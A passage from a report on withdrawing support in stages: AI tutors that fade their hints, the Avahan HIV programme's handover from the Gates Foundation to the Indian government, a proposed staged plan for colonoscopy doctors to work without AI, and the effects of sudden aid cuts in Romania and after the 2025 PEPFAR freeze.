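**Knowing when to reduce help is the hardest part of the design.** The simplified rule uses right and wrong attempts, but people in a conversation often don't give an answer that software can mark. Hou and colleagues examined 515 occasions when their tutor reduced its help, and only 282 came after the person had answered its question. In the other cases, people had often pasted in a corrected plan or program, or said they were fine.

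The researchers looked at decisions that were still unsettled when the tutor cut its help, and counted how often the tutor later had to give them away. It did so 29% of the time when the person's message had been about that decision, and 40% of the time when it had been about something else. The length of the message made little difference. A tutor should therefore check what a reply is about rather than treat a long reply as a sign of understanding. In work with checkable results, such as finding planted errors in a contract, a correct attempt is a clearer sign of understanding.

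Help can also start automatically after a mistake. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes a small experiment in one Tennessee class, in which researchers randomised whether students had an AI tutor and whether they had to use it after a mistake. AI help made students more likely to get the next question right. Its effect on a short test a week later was positive but small and uncertain.

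### When the person has to work alone

Hou's rule never removes help completely, because even level 1 tells the person which decision needs to be made. Noticing that a decision is needed can be the hardest part of a job. A junior lawyer may know what to do about a missing liability clause but not notice that it is missing until somebody asks her about it.

A designer could extend the rule so that after a certain number of successes in a row at level 1, the tutor gives no help on the next problem. If the person solves it, the tutor stays off for that kind of problem. If not, the tutor returns to level 1. Nobody has tested this addition in this form.

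The length of the run matters. Suppose each decision has two options, so someone who guesses is right half the time, and suppose someone competent is right 90% of the time.

| Successes required in a row | Chance that a guesser passes | Chance that a competent person passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 81% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 73% |
| 5 | 3% | 59% |

Requiring a longer run of correct answers before withdrawing help lets fewer guessers through, but it also means more people keep getting help they no longer need. In an exercise, a failed solo attempt does no harm, so a run of two or three is enough. If the next problem is a real client's contract, the firm should require a longer run or have someone check the work.

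Kadir (2026), in *LearnAdapt Praxis*, describes a workplace training system that switches help off at a fixed stage. An employee might use it to plan an AI service that handles enquiries about training. She first writes her own response, which the system saves and locks before any coaching begins. She then studies the course material, drafts a specification with an AI coach, and records how she checked it. The coach is instructed to ask one short question and give at most one piece of support at a time.

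Finally, she gets a new scenario. The system keeps the coach off and her earlier work hidden until she has submitted a response and declared that it is her own. A human trainer can then compare her locked first response with her final one, although the two scenarios may not be equally hard.

Kadir tested the software with 120 scripted runs and no human learners. All 3,990 checks gave the expected result, including those that tried to get coaching during the final stage. The tests show that the system applies its own restrictions correctly, but not that anyone learns from it. Kadir acknowledges that an employee could still open another AI tool in the meantime.

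Praxis stops helping everyone at the same stage, whatever they can do by then, so it doesn't fade its help the way Hou's tutor does. In *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice*, Woollaston, Flanagan and colleagues (2026) propose that tutors withdraw help in response to signs of lasting mastery, and that a teacher be able to override them. They concede that judging when to withdraw help is hard for people as well as for AI, and they report no test of their proposals.

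### Restoring a skill that someone has lost

The randomised trials above tested people who were learning something for the first time or practising something recently taught, and the results were mixed. None of them recruited people who had once been good at a task and had become worse at it through relying on AI. The colonoscopy studies looked for lost skill but didn't test a way of getting it back. So these studies give some evidence on how AI should help a beginner, but none on how it should help a doctor whose unaided detection rate has fallen.

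The same design may not suit both beginners and lapsed experts. Hou and colleagues cite research showing that people need less guidance the more they already know. A lapsed expert may still know most of what she needs but be slow or out of the habit of looking for certain problems, so hints written for a beginner could waste her time. She might recover just by doing the task alone for a few weeks, in which case she would be better off without an AI tutor.

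If a lawyer does need help, an AI assistant could first give her several complete tasks without hints and compare her results with her earlier record. Suppose she used to find 70% of the planted errors in a contract and now finds 62%. If she mainly misses errors in payment terms, she can practise only those. The assistant could also offer a reminder before an explanation, and end the training when she is back at 70%.

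A firm could test whether a tutor helps staff regain lost skills. Among staff whose unaided scores have fallen, it would randomly assign half to practise alone and half to practise for the same amount of time with a tutor that gives hints. A test without AI some weeks later would show which group had recovered more. To find out whether the practice itself was worth the time, the firm would need a third group that did no special practice.

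### Whether people will just use a tool that answers

An assistant that withholds answers has to compete with assistants that give them. In *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026), a physics teacher describes building a tutor for a course of about 15 students. It worked very well for students willing to engage with it, but it was useless for those who wanted the answer, because an unrestricted model was "two browser tabs away".

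*Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026) reports a survey that asked 330 students in advance what help they wanted. Of these, 66% chose hints that would let them continue thinking, and 3% chose being given the correct answer.

Students behave differently under pressure. Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails*, gave 885 programming students an assistant that withheld solutions unless they pressed a button to reveal them. Half pressed it for at least one of three problems, and 14% for all three. Students in the bottom quarter of the class were twice as likely as those in the top quarter to press it for all three. Students cited time pressure, poor self-control and curiosity among their reasons.

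This course may have encouraged the behaviour, because it gave marks for solving the problems and told students they were welcome to use the button. On the other hand, the researchers couldn't see whether students also used ChatGPT. Half the students never pressed the button, so not everyone takes an easy option when it is offered.

**People may also ignore a tutor without switching to another tool.** In a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose year groups to use Khan Academy, an online practice platform, in their remedial maths sessions. Its AI tutor, Khanmigo, was set to coach students without giving answers. In the second year, 96% of students sent Khanmigo at least one message, but the typical student used it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical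 question or a reasoning step. Chalkbeat reported that some students tried to get Khanmigo to give them the answers.

Maths scores did rise, by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. That is about what earlier research would predict from Khan Academy practice without AI, so the tutor may have added little. In January 2026 Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically beside each exercise, but the researchers found no detectable change in how much students used it. Another AI tutoring programme fared worse. LA School Report describes students averaging about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, when the schools expected two half-hour sessions.

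AI companies now offer learning modes in their general chatbots. OpenAI's study mode in ChatGPT guides users through a problem step by step, and Anthropic's Claude has a similar learning mode, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches study mode for ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* said the company planned to build this behaviour into its main models later. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Launches Study Mode in ChatGPT to Promote Active Learning* reported that OpenAI also aimed to publish usage data. There appears to be no public figure for the share of users who turn study mode on.

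OpenAI tested study mode in a randomised study with more than 300 college students preparing for exams. TechDefused's *OpenAI launches framework to track how AI affects student learning over time* describes the results as mixed by subject, with scores about 15% higher than the control group's in microeconomics. The control group used ordinary online resources without AI, so the study doesn't show whether study mode teaches more than plain ChatGPT, which is what a student deciding whether to turn it on would want to know.

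The objection is largely right about people left to choose for themselves, particularly near a deadline. They may not notice a reason to choose differently. The Turkish students who used the plain chatbot did worse on the exam but didn't think they had learned less, and those who used the tutor wrongly thought they had done better. A company that earns more when people use its product more also has little reason to correct them.

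The objection is weaker where a school or employer controls the setting. In the Turkish trial, a teacher and a member of staff made sure students opened nothing else on their laptops, so the tutor was tested without a rival tool. Organised time can also raise use. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) reports on a programme in India that set aside and supervised time each week for practice on Khan Academy. Use rose from 7 to 47 minutes a week, and maths scores rose by almost half a standard deviation over 31 weeks.

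An employer could use this arrangement without restricting AI for the rest of the week. A law firm might set aside an hour on Thursdays for junior lawyers to review old contracts with a tutor that gives only hints, and let them use any approved assistant for clients' work. No client is waiting for a review of an old contract, so the lawyers wouldn't face the kind of deadline that led some of Kapoor's students to press the button. The firm would still have to keep the hour free when work gets busy, and check that the lawyers aren't pasting the contracts into another assistant.

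## Withdrawing support in stages

An organisation that wants its staff to do some of their work without AI has to decide how many of them should start at once. If everyone starts on the same day, a mistake in the plan affects everyone's work. Starting with a few people takes longer but leaves time to correct the plan.

Avahan, an HIV prevention programme in India, moved from a foreign donor to the Indian government in three rounds of increasing size. Bennett, Singh and colleagues (2015), in *Transitioning a Large Scale HIV/AIDS Prevention Program to Local Stakeholders*, evaluated the handover as it happened. They knew of no other evaluation that had followed a donor's exit in this way.

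### What the Gates Foundation handed over

The Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation started Avahan in 2003. It paid for about 200 local projects, or sites, in six states. They served some 200,000 female sex workers, 80,000 men who have sex with men and transgender people, and 20,000 people who injected drugs. Peer educators, most of them from these groups, visited people, handed out condoms and referred them to clinics. Sites also treated sexually transmitted infections, held social events and sent help when someone was attacked or arrested.

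The foundation planned its exit from early on. It signed a first agreement with the government in 2006 and a second, with a timetable, in 2009. The phase-over covered money and management. In each state, a large charity had supervised the sites for the foundation, and a government body called a State AIDS Control Society took over that job. Most of the small organisations that ran the sites stayed and signed government contracts, so the people doing the daily work already knew how to do it. By 2009 the government was also running about 1,200 similar projects of its own.

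About 10% of the sites moved in 2009, 20% in 2011 and the remaining 70% in 2012.

### What failed in 2009

Sites in the first round began preparing only one to three months before the handover. Planners matched budgets and staffing to government rules but did not allow for the time government payments and deliveries would take to start. The government often issued contracts months after the official handover date, and in the meantime sites ran short of cash and condoms.

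Nobody had agreed what the charities should do after the handover. In one state the government body told the charity to stop working with the sites it had handed over. In others both organisations stepped in, which confused the staff. Bennett, Rodriguez and colleagues (2015), in *Management practices to support donor transition*, add that the first round had no budget or staff of its own, and that the two sides distrusted each other. The government inspected the sites before accepting them, and one official recalled that some of the reports were "pretty depressing".

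Many peer educators heard about the handover late or not at all. In *From me to HIV*, Rodríguez, Tripathi and colleagues describe one in the state of Karnataka who realised that the management had changed only when there was no longer any food or drink to offer visitors.

### What the later rounds added

| | 2009 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sites | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Start of preparation | 1 to 3 months before | 6 months before, on average | 9 months before, on average |
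| Transition managers | None | One in each state charity and one at the foundation | As in 2011 |
| Reserves of supplies or money | None planned | In two states | At all sites |
| Help after the handover | No agreement | Agreed in advance | A standard package |
| Site managers who called the handover smooth | No survey | 79% | 93% |

A transition manager ran the handover. Buffer stocks were reserves of condoms and medicines for use if government deliveries came late, and some sites also had a reserve of money. The support agreements set out what the charity would do after the handover and how much it could spend.

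Sites also switched to government pay scales, staffing rules and report forms while the foundation was still funding them. Evaluators call this alignment. One charity in Maharashtra cut its sites' salaries to government levels two years before the handover. Fewer staff left than the charity had feared. If many had left, it would have had two years to respond, whereas ADRA's farmers in Honduras had no such trial period.

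By 2012 the foundation had a standard timetable:

- **12 months before handover:** agree a step-by-step plan with the government, and the criteria for choosing sites.
- **6 months before:** review each site's figures and begin staff training, with more training at 3 months and 1 month.
- **3 to 6 months before:** hold a mock assessment of each site, then a real one together with the government.
- **1 to 2 months before:** sign the agreement on later support.
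- **Afterwards:** visit the sites every month together with government staff.

Sites that still had buffer stocks from the foundation put off ordering from the government. At handover in 2012, only 38% of sites were buying medicines for sexually transmitted infections entirely through government channels, down from 56% in 2011. A reserve can cover a gap in supplies, but it also delays the first real test of the new supplier until the old one has gone. A site could avoid this by placing some orders with the new supplier early, while keeping the reserve.

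The rise from 79% to 93% is weak evidence that the extra preparation worked. The percentages represent about 22 of 28 managers in one round and 39 of 42 in the other, so the difference could be due to chance. The managers also depended on the government for their contracts by the time they answered.

The contrast with 2009 is more striking, but it rests on case studies of four sites because the foundation commissioned the evaluation too late for a survey that year. Experience from the first round may have helped, but so may the two extra years that the charities and the government had to get used to each other.

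Some people involved in the handover also thought the last round was too big for them to apply everything they had learned, and would have preferred to transfer more sites in 2011. There was also little time between the last two rounds to write down what had worked. *How the Avahan HIV prevention program transitioned from the Gates Foundation* (Sgaier, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2013), written partly by people who ran the programme, still recommends dividing a handover into phases because this allows corrections.

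### What the handover cost

After the handover, budgets were lower at 63% of sites. About 30% ran out of condoms or medicines at some point in the first few months, and more than half had cash flow problems at some point. In each round, more than half of the managers said that the flexibility of management had changed, and none of them thought it had improved. For instance, they found it harder to move money between budget lines or carry it over to the next period.

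Most managers who noticed a difference in supervision, or in how sites used data, thought it was an improvement.

The people the programme served were less happy. They told Rodríguez and colleagues that the sites had stopped holding celebrations and treating ordinary illnesses, including their children's, and now focused mainly on HIV tests. Many complained that government condoms smelled or broke. Peer educators lost pay and travel money, and some felt pressured to bring people in for testing. Bennett and colleagues found that even a small saving, cutting the money for tea and snacks, did disproportionate damage to morale.

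Although others thought the service had got worse, many people preferred being treated at the same clinics as everybody else and said that government staff had become more respectful. Transgender people were more worried about being recognised at these clinics. At one site in Andhra Pradesh, people who had disliked the government clinic at first were broadly satisfied with it when researchers returned.

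These complaints would not have shown up in the programme's main figures, because a person can receive the same number of visits and condoms and still lose the parts of the service she valued most. Peer educators reached about 74% of the target group in an average month, and sites handed out about 38 condoms per person. Neither figure fell over the six months after the handover.

### Scoring readiness before the handover

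Transition readiness means how well prepared an organisation is, before handover, to run the work itself. In *The Avahan Transition*, Ozawa, Singh and colleagues (2016) tried to measure it by surveying 80 sites at handover and scoring each answer 0, 1 or 2. For medicines, a site scored 0 if it still used the foundation's supply chain, 1 if it had changed some of its purchasing, and 2 if it followed government rules completely.

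They began with 21 questions and dropped 6 that had little relation to the rest. The other 15 give a score out of 30, and fall into three groups:

- **Capacity**, such as working links with government clinics that offer HIV tests and treatment.
- **Alignment**, such as using the government's budget rules and report forms.
- **Communication**, such as whether staff had heard about the handover and contributed to the plans.

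The groups are approximate. A statistical procedure grouped questions whose answers tended to go together, and it put the question about buying condoms under communication.

Sites did well overall, averaging 24.3 out of 30, but they did poorly on buying medicines. That was the lowest-scoring question, with an average of 0.96 out of 2, and supplies were one of the things that later failed. Nearly every site passed the question on following government staffing rules, with an average of 1.95, so it was of little use for distinguishing ready sites from unready ones.

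Sites with higher readiness scores reached more of their target group after the handover (p < 0.01) and handed out more condoms (p = 0.03). If the analysis used the raw score out of 30, each extra point was associated with contacting about 2.5 percentage points more of the target group each month.

The link between a site's readiness score and its coverage after the handover is partly circular, because one of the 15 readiness questions is about how much of the target group the site was already contacting. A site that reached most people before the handover would probably reach most people afterwards. But almost every site got full marks on that question, so it can't explain much of the link. Readiness also predicted how coverage changed after the handover, which is harder to explain this way. Even so, a well-run site would probably score well and keep its services going whether or not the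 preparation itself made any difference.

Ozawa and colleagues also measured institutionalisation, meaning how far the organisation that takes over a programme makes its practices routine. About a year after the handover, they asked managers how regularly sites still followed 12 of Avahan's practices, such as having a committee of community members oversee the work. Readiness did not predict institutionalisation, which in turn did not predict coverage or condom distribution.

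Keeping a programme's practices may still matter. For coverage, the estimated effect of institutionalisation was larger than that of readiness (3.06 against 2.47), but too imprecise to be statistically significant (p = 0.08). For condoms, it was close to zero. The two scales also partly conflict, because a site became ready by adopting the government's methods but scored well on institutionalisation by keeping Avahan's. Still, the result suggests that a handover can change how people work without reducing how much they do.

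### How far to trust the Avahan results

The evaluation had no comparison group, so it can't show that preparation caused the smoother rounds or the steady coverage. Ozawa and colleagues also report that ten sites due to move in 2012 were late and dropped out of the follow-up survey. If they were late because they were struggling, the results look better than they should.

Conditions were also unusually good. India's national AIDS plan had a budget of $2.5 billion and already aimed to serve the same groups. Few ministries taking over a foreign programme have that much money or interest in it. The foundation also stayed partly involved, funding a third phase of Avahan from 2014 to 2017 that supported 87 community organisations, according to Mahapatra, Walia and colleagues (2020), in *Sustaining consistent condom use among female sex workers by addressing their vulnerabilities*.

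Six months was also too short to find out whether the government would keep paying. *Sex Worker Community-led Interventions Interrupt Sexually Transmitted Infection/Human Immunodeficiency Virus Transmission* (Reza-Paul, Steen and colleagues, 2019) describes a former Avahan site in Mysore that sex workers ran themselves. The site did well through the handover, and its clinics found 5 infections with symptoms in 2013, compared with 586 in 2005. When government payments stopped from May 2014 to February 2015, visits, condom distribution and check-ups fell sharply, and infections surged.

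Services recovered when the money returned, so the staff evidently still knew how to do the work. Services declined again during another interruption in 2016. NDTV reported that the national programme also ran short of condoms after the government cut federal AIDS funding by a fifth. An official blamed the cut and a delayed purchase.

### Withdrawing AI from experienced doctors

The rest of this section applies Avahan's methods to a hospital unit that performs colonoscopies. The unit would keep its AI but have doctors do a small share of examinations without it, so this is a phase-down rather than a handover. No one appears to have tested such a plan. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a 2026 review, reports no consensus even on how doctors and AI should work together.

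In the Norwegian trial *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 13 doctors performed colonoscopies without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI and 27.2% after it was withdrawn. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9% and 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant after adjusting for differences between patients, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest loss or gain.

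The Polish study gives more reason for caution. The date determined whether the AI was on, so no doctor had to choose to work without it. In the three months after the AI arrived, 47% of the examinations in the study were unaided. Even so, Budzyń and colleagues found that unaided detection fell. If the cause was lost skill, doing almost half of all examinations without AI was not enough to prevent it. But the cause may have been something else, such as the change in patients that winter, in which case the study offers little evidence about how much practice doctors need.

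### A staged plan for a unit of 20 doctors

Suppose that 20 experienced doctors each do 50 colonoscopies a month, all with AI. The unit wants each doctor to do 3 of the 50 without it, in a single session. That is 6%, a little under the 7.5% ceiling from the earlier break-even calculation. All the numbers in this plan are invented. Two doctors start first, then 4 more, then the other 14, following Avahan's proportions.

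| Step | When | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Put one person in charge and tell all the staff | Months 1 to 3 | Aid: the 2009 round had no manager, and many staff heard late |
| Test every doctor on recorded examinations | Months 1 to 3, then at each review | Aid for checking readiness first; AI for the need to measure skill, because the studies disagree |
| Rehearse the unaided session with the AI still on | The month before each group starts | Aid: sites used government rules before the handover |
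| Start 2 doctors, then 4, then 14 | Months 4, 11 and 18 | Aid: Avahan's three rounds |
| Switch the AI off automatically for the session | From month 4 | AI: the Polish centres did this by date |
| Have a second reader watch | Each group's first six months | Aid, by analogy with buffer stocks; untested with AI |
| Pause if the reader catches too many misses | Throughout | Neither: arithmetic on invented figures |
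| Review before the next group starts | Months 10, 17 and 24 | Aid: the gaps between Avahan's rounds |
| Make a separate plan for trainees | Throughout | AI: beginners may respond differently |

**Preparation.** The person in charge needs paid time for the job. She should brief the doctors, and also the nurses and booking staff, who will have to manage the sessions. In the rehearsal, each doctor runs a session with the AI still on, but with the same staff, appointment lengths and forms that she will have when it is off. If the appointments are too short, the unit finds out before any patient is seen without AI.

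Trainees need a separate plan for withdrawing AI. AI raised detection among the less experienced doctors in Norway while they used it, but not among the experienced ones. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six doctors, found that learning with AI improved trainees' later examinations. Taking AI away from beginners to protect their skill might therefore be a mistake.

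In the entry test, each doctor watches recordings that contain 40 known growths, mixed with others that contain none, and marks what she sees. She passes if she finds at least 32 growths without marking too many healthy areas. A doctor who finds 85% of growths in the long run has about an 86% chance of finding at least 32, while one who finds 70% has about an 11% chance.

Some good doctors will therefore fail by bad luck, so those who fail should get more practice on recordings and try again with new ones rather than be excluded. The unit should choose the first two doctors at random from those who pass, because volunteers may be unusually keen and the plan has to work for the other 18 as well.

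**The second reader.** During an unaided session, a colleague in the room watches the AI's output on a screen that the doctor can't see. When the doctor says she has finished inspecting a stretch of bowel, the colleague points out anything she missed, and she can go back for it. This protects patients, just as spare condoms protected people whose site was waiting for a delivery. It also shows the doctor her mistakes straight away and lets the unit count them.

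How much protection patients need is uncertain. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points, but the experienced Norwegian doctors did no better with it. The reader would also take a lot of a colleague's time, 21 hours a month for the last group alone if an examination takes half an hour.

A reader could also cause the problem Avahan had with its buffer stocks. A doctor who knows someone will catch her mistakes may look less carefully, and the unit won't find out how well she performs alone. The reader should therefore attend only one session in three after each group's first six months.

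**The pause rule.** The unit counts the examinations in which the reader sees a growth after the doctor has found none. In the earlier worked example, doctors using AI found growths in 32% of examinations. Without AI, skilled doctors found them in 28%, and doctors who had lost the skill found them in 22%. If the reader and the AI together find what a doctor with AI would, the count should be about 4% of examinations for skilled doctors and 10% for those who have lost the skill.

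| Group | Unaided examinations in six months | Pause at this count | Chance of a needless pause | Chance of a pause if skill is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 doctors | 36 | 4 | 5% | 49% |
| 4 doctors | 72 | 6 | 7% | 74% |
| 14 doctors | 252 | 16 | 5% | 98% |

With only two doctors, the rule would miss a serious loss of skill about half the time, so six months in the first round without triggering it does not prove that the doctors can manage without AI. The first round can reveal practical problems, such as an AI that fails to switch off or a reader who keeps being called away. Avahan's first round exposed similar problems with contracts and deliveries. The unit should also stop at once, whatever the count, if a patient is seriously harmed in an unaided session.

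Avahan's experience is an argument against having a pause rule. Its 2009 round went ahead although the sites weren't ready, and Bennett and colleagues think this convinced everyone that the later deadlines were real. If doctors expect the unit to postpone each round, they have less reason to prepare. But Avahan's approach left sites without condoms, and a hospital can't knowingly put patients at risk to show that its deadlines are real. As a compromise, the unit could pause only for harm or missed growths, not for late preparation. When it paused, it would set a restart date six weeks ahead and use the time to give the doctors more practice on recordings.

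Each review takes a month, and no new doctor starts until the unit has fixed any problems the review found. The unit should ask nurses and patients, as well as doctors, what has changed, because Avahan's managers and the people they served gave such different accounts. It should also judge doctors by what they find, even if they inspect the bowel differently when the AI is off. If the second review shows that staff are struggling to arrange enough readers, the unit can split the last group into two groups of seven and start them a few months apart.

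Staging also gives the unit a comparison group, which Avahan's evaluators lacked. At the second review, 6 doctors have been doing unaided sessions and 14 have not. If the unit chose the order at random and retests everyone with new recordings, it can compare how the two groups' scores have changed since the start.

The comparison would still be rough. With 40 growths in each test, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points from chance alone, so only an effect of about 8 points or more would be clearly detectable. Several hospitals could follow the same plan and pool their results to reduce this error. They could also give some doctors 3 unaided examinations a month and others 10, to find out how much practice is enough.

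## Preparing for a sudden loss of support

When a donor suddenly stops funding a clinic, or an office's AI provider goes down, the organization can't pause the withdrawal if something goes wrong, as a hospital phasing out AI in stages could. Two aid cases give some idea of which work fails first after a sudden loss and what keeps the rest going.

### Romania after the Global Fund left

The Global Fund, an international body that pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, ended its HIV support to Romania in June 2010. It had helped pay for needle exchanges, where charities give clean syringes to people who inject drugs so they don't spread HIV by sharing. *The impact of transition from Global Fund Support to governmental funding* (2016), a case study summary by the drug policy network IDPC, notes that there was no plan to replace the money.

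The number of charities running syringe exchanges fell from six in 2009 to two in 2012. The number of syringes they gave out each year fell from 1.65 million to 1 million, or from 95 to 52 per person who injected drugs. These figures come from ECDC and EMCDDA's *Roundtable on the HIV situation among people who inject drugs in Romania* (2013), a meeting report by the European Union's agencies for disease control and drugs. New HIV diagnoses among people who inject drugs rose from 9 in 2010 to 255 in 2012.

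Extra testing doesn't explain the rise. Public health facilities tested 626 people who inject drugs in 2007 and only 49 in 2011.

### Where the conflicting percentages come from

Published accounts differ on how much HIV prevalence (the share of people who have HIV) rose among people who inject drugs. IDPC's summary gives a rise from 1.1% in 2009 to 53% in 2013, while the Eurasian Harm Reduction Association's *The impact of the Global Fund's Eligibility Policy on access of KAPs* gives a rise from 3.3% to 27.5% over the same years. The figures differ mainly because they describe different groups of people.

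| Prevalence | Year | People covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 2008 | 182 people registering for drug treatment |
| 3.3% | 2009 | 329 people registering for drug treatment |
| 4.2% | 2010 | 288 people registering for drug treatment |
| 11.6% | 2011 | 216 people registering for drug treatment |
| 24.9% | 2012 | People in Bucharest starting substitution treatment, such as methadone |
| 53.3% | 2012 | 417 people who inject drugs in Bucharest, recruited for a survey |

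The first four rows are from IDPC's *HIV/AIDS among injecting drug users in Romania* (2012) and combine test results with self-reported status. The 3.3% is clearly from this series, and the 27.5% looks like a later figure from a similar series.

The 53% comes from the Bucharest survey, which took place in 2012, not 2013. It used respondent-driven sampling, in which each participant recruits acquaintances. People who know each other may also share syringes, so the survey could have picked up clusters of infection.

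The source of the 1.1% is less certain, but it matches the treatment figure for 2008 (2 of 182 people). If that is the source, the jump from 1.1% to 53% compares people seeking treatment with surveyed people who inject drugs in the capital, so part of the jump comes from the change of group.

In IDPC's summary, prevalence then falls to 21.4% in 2014. HIV infection is lifelong, so a real fall of that size would mean a large share of infected people had died or stopped injecting within about two years. A switch back to a different data source is a more likely explanation.

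The fairest comparison is among people entering treatment in Bucharest, where HIV prevalence rose sixfold, from 4.1% in 2010 to 24.9% in 2012. Experts at ECDC and EMCDDA's *3rd Meeting on detecting and responding to outbreaks of HIV among people* (2013) put prevalence between 23% and 53%, and warned that all of the samples might be unrepresentative.

### How much the exit explains

New drugs reached Romania just as the aid money ran out. In a 2009 survey of people who inject drugs, 97% mainly injected heroin. A year later, 31% mainly injected stimulants, most of them synthetic drugs that were legal at the time. Stimulants wear off faster than heroin, and the Eurasian Harm Reduction Association reports that some people injected up to ten times a day.

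As a rough calculation, if a typical person went from two injections a day to four, the number of clean syringes per injection would have halved even with no cut in supply. The cut left 55% of the earlier supply (52/95), so the two changes together would have left about 27% as many clean syringes per injection as before. On these assumptions, the exit and the new drugs did similar damage, and each made the other's effect worse.

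Comparison with Hungary helps to separate the causes. Hungary had a similar shift in the drugs people injected, and its exchanges gave out 35% fewer syringes per person in 2012 than in 2011. Yet it recorded almost no HIV among people who inject. Fewer syringes and more injecting may therefore do little harm until the virus is spreading. But Hungary still gave out 74 syringes per person, and its cut came later.

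In Greece, new cases in this group rose from 15 in 2010 to 522 in 2012, during an economic crisis. The two countries had similar types of the virus, so travellers may have carried it between them.

Syringe supply doesn't explain the later trend either. According to UNAIDS's *Country Progress Report on AIDS* (2015), new diagnoses among people who inject fell from 238 in 2013 to 165 in 2014, while the number of exchange sites fell from seven to three. Many of those at greatest risk may already have had HIV by then.

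EMCDDA and ECDC (2012) concluded that the outbreaks coincided with low or falling levels of prevention services, but that a causal link was difficult to prove. The exit probably made Romania's outbreak larger by removing protection as the danger grew, though how much larger is unknown. The coincidence itself is a warning for anyone planning for a loss of support, because help may disappear just when people need more of it than usual.

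### Why national income was a poor test of readiness

Romania lost its grant largely because it was doing well. It had joined the European Union in 2007, and the World Bank classed it as upper-middle income. Under the Global Fund's rules, a country at that income level could get HIV funding only if it was on the official list of aid recipients, which excludes EU members.

The Romanian state could afford needle exchanges but chose to spend its money elsewhere. In 2014 it spent about $70 million on HIV treatment and care and about $0.5 million on prevention. A year of treatment cost around €6,000 per patient, while the Eurasian Harm Reduction Association's *Romania* puts the cost of needle exchange at about €112 per client. The money spent treating one patient for a year could have paid for about 53 people to use an exchange.

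National income measures only one of the three conditions that Rogers and Coates identified, which is resources. It doesn't measure whether officials want to serve a group that many voters dislike, or whether a ministry can pay charities to do it. Aidspan's *Are EECA Countries Able to Sustain Harm Reduction Programs?* reports a later assessment of readiness to take over these services, in which Romania scored 31% and Macedonia, in the same income group, scored 47%.

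In 2013, Romanian charities applied for funding under an exception for countries where political barriers blocked services. The Fund rejected them because it attributed the lack of services to a shortage of money or political will rather than to political barriers. A company's size or profits would also be a poor guide to how well it would cope without AI, because a rich firm may have nobody left who can do the work.

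### The American aid freeze of January 2025

PEPFAR, the American HIV programme, was supporting treatment for about 20 million people when the US government froze foreign aid on 20 January 2025. Four days later, the government ordered aid organisations to stop work. A waiver in early February let some life-saving services restart, but the government later cancelled many contracts and closed USAID.

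*The Impact of the United States Foreign Aid Freeze on HIV Service* (Honermann, Grimsrud and colleagues, 2026) used records from 31,628 clinics and outreach sites to measure what changed after the freeze.

| Service | Change at all sites | Change at clinics that reported every quarter |
|---|---|---|
| People on treatment | −1% | +0.3% |
| HIV tests | −18% | −6% |
| New diagnoses | −25% | −13% |
| People starting treatment | −24% | −16% |
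| People starting preventive drugs | −33% | −27% |

The first row compares the last quarter of each year, and the others compare full years. PEPFAR's 2025 fiscal year began in October 2024, so the full-year totals include more than three months before the freeze and understate its immediate effect.

The two columns differ because some clinics stopped sending in data, though they may have kept treating people. In the quarter of the freeze, the recorded number of people on treatment fell by 3.5 million. At clinics that reported throughout, it fell by about 353,000, or 2.3%, so anyone relying on the raw totals would have badly overestimated the loss. The data don't show what happened to the 442,000 people who had been getting treatment at clinics that dropped out of the records altogether.

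### South Africa, East Africa and Uganda

**South Africa's** government paid for 86% of the country's HIV treatment in 2023, according to *The cost of the plunge*, while PEPFAR paid for half of prevention. *PEPFAR pause destabilized South African HIV care system* (Schneider, 2026) describes a survey of 36 clinics in KwaZulu-Natal province. Nearly 40% reported disruption, and 30% had laid off staff, mostly data clerks and community health workers. About 10% reported disrupted treatment. These percentages are imprecise because the survey covered so few clinics.

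Some of the disrupted clinics got no money directly from the United States, but they belonged to a system in which other clinics, laboratories and outreach teams did.

**In East Africa**, researchers compared the first five weeks after the freeze with the same weeks of 2024 at 189 clinics in Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania. *How U.S. HIV Funding Cuts Quickly Affected Care in East Africa* (Colliver, 2026) reports that the number of new patients fell by 59%, and the number of tests of whether treatment was working fell by 33%. Existing patients mostly kept their treatment. The steepest falls were among men and young people, who were already less likely to get care.

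Uganda lost 36% of its PEPFAR spending and 12,342 staff between 2024 and 2025, yet ended the year with 2.1% more people on treatment, according to amfAR's *Uganda PEPFAR 2025 Data Release*. During the aid freeze, though, the number on treatment at clinics that reported every quarter fell by 87,000 (6%), from 1.42 million to 1.33 million, before recovering. Some of those 87,000 people may have missed medicine, while others may have been treated by clinics too short of staff to record it.

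None of these comparisons includes similar clinics unaffected by the freeze, so other changes could have contributed to the falls. But the falls were sudden and came straight after the order.

### What kept some clinics running

The medicine patients already had at home probably did the most to protect them. Just before the freeze, half of PEPFAR's patients were collecting six months of pills at a time, and another 36% three to five months' worth.

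Suppose clinics close for 30 days and patients' refill dates are spread evenly over the year. Everyone on monthly refills would run out during the closure, compared with a third of patients on three-month refills and a sixth of those on six-month refills. Longer refills mean fewer people need the clinic while it is shut, though they don't make the clinic itself any stronger. *Impact of US government funding freezes on the HIV response* (Brazier, Duda and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 76 clinics and programmes in 32 countries and found that longer refills were also the most common response to the freeze, at 21% of sites.

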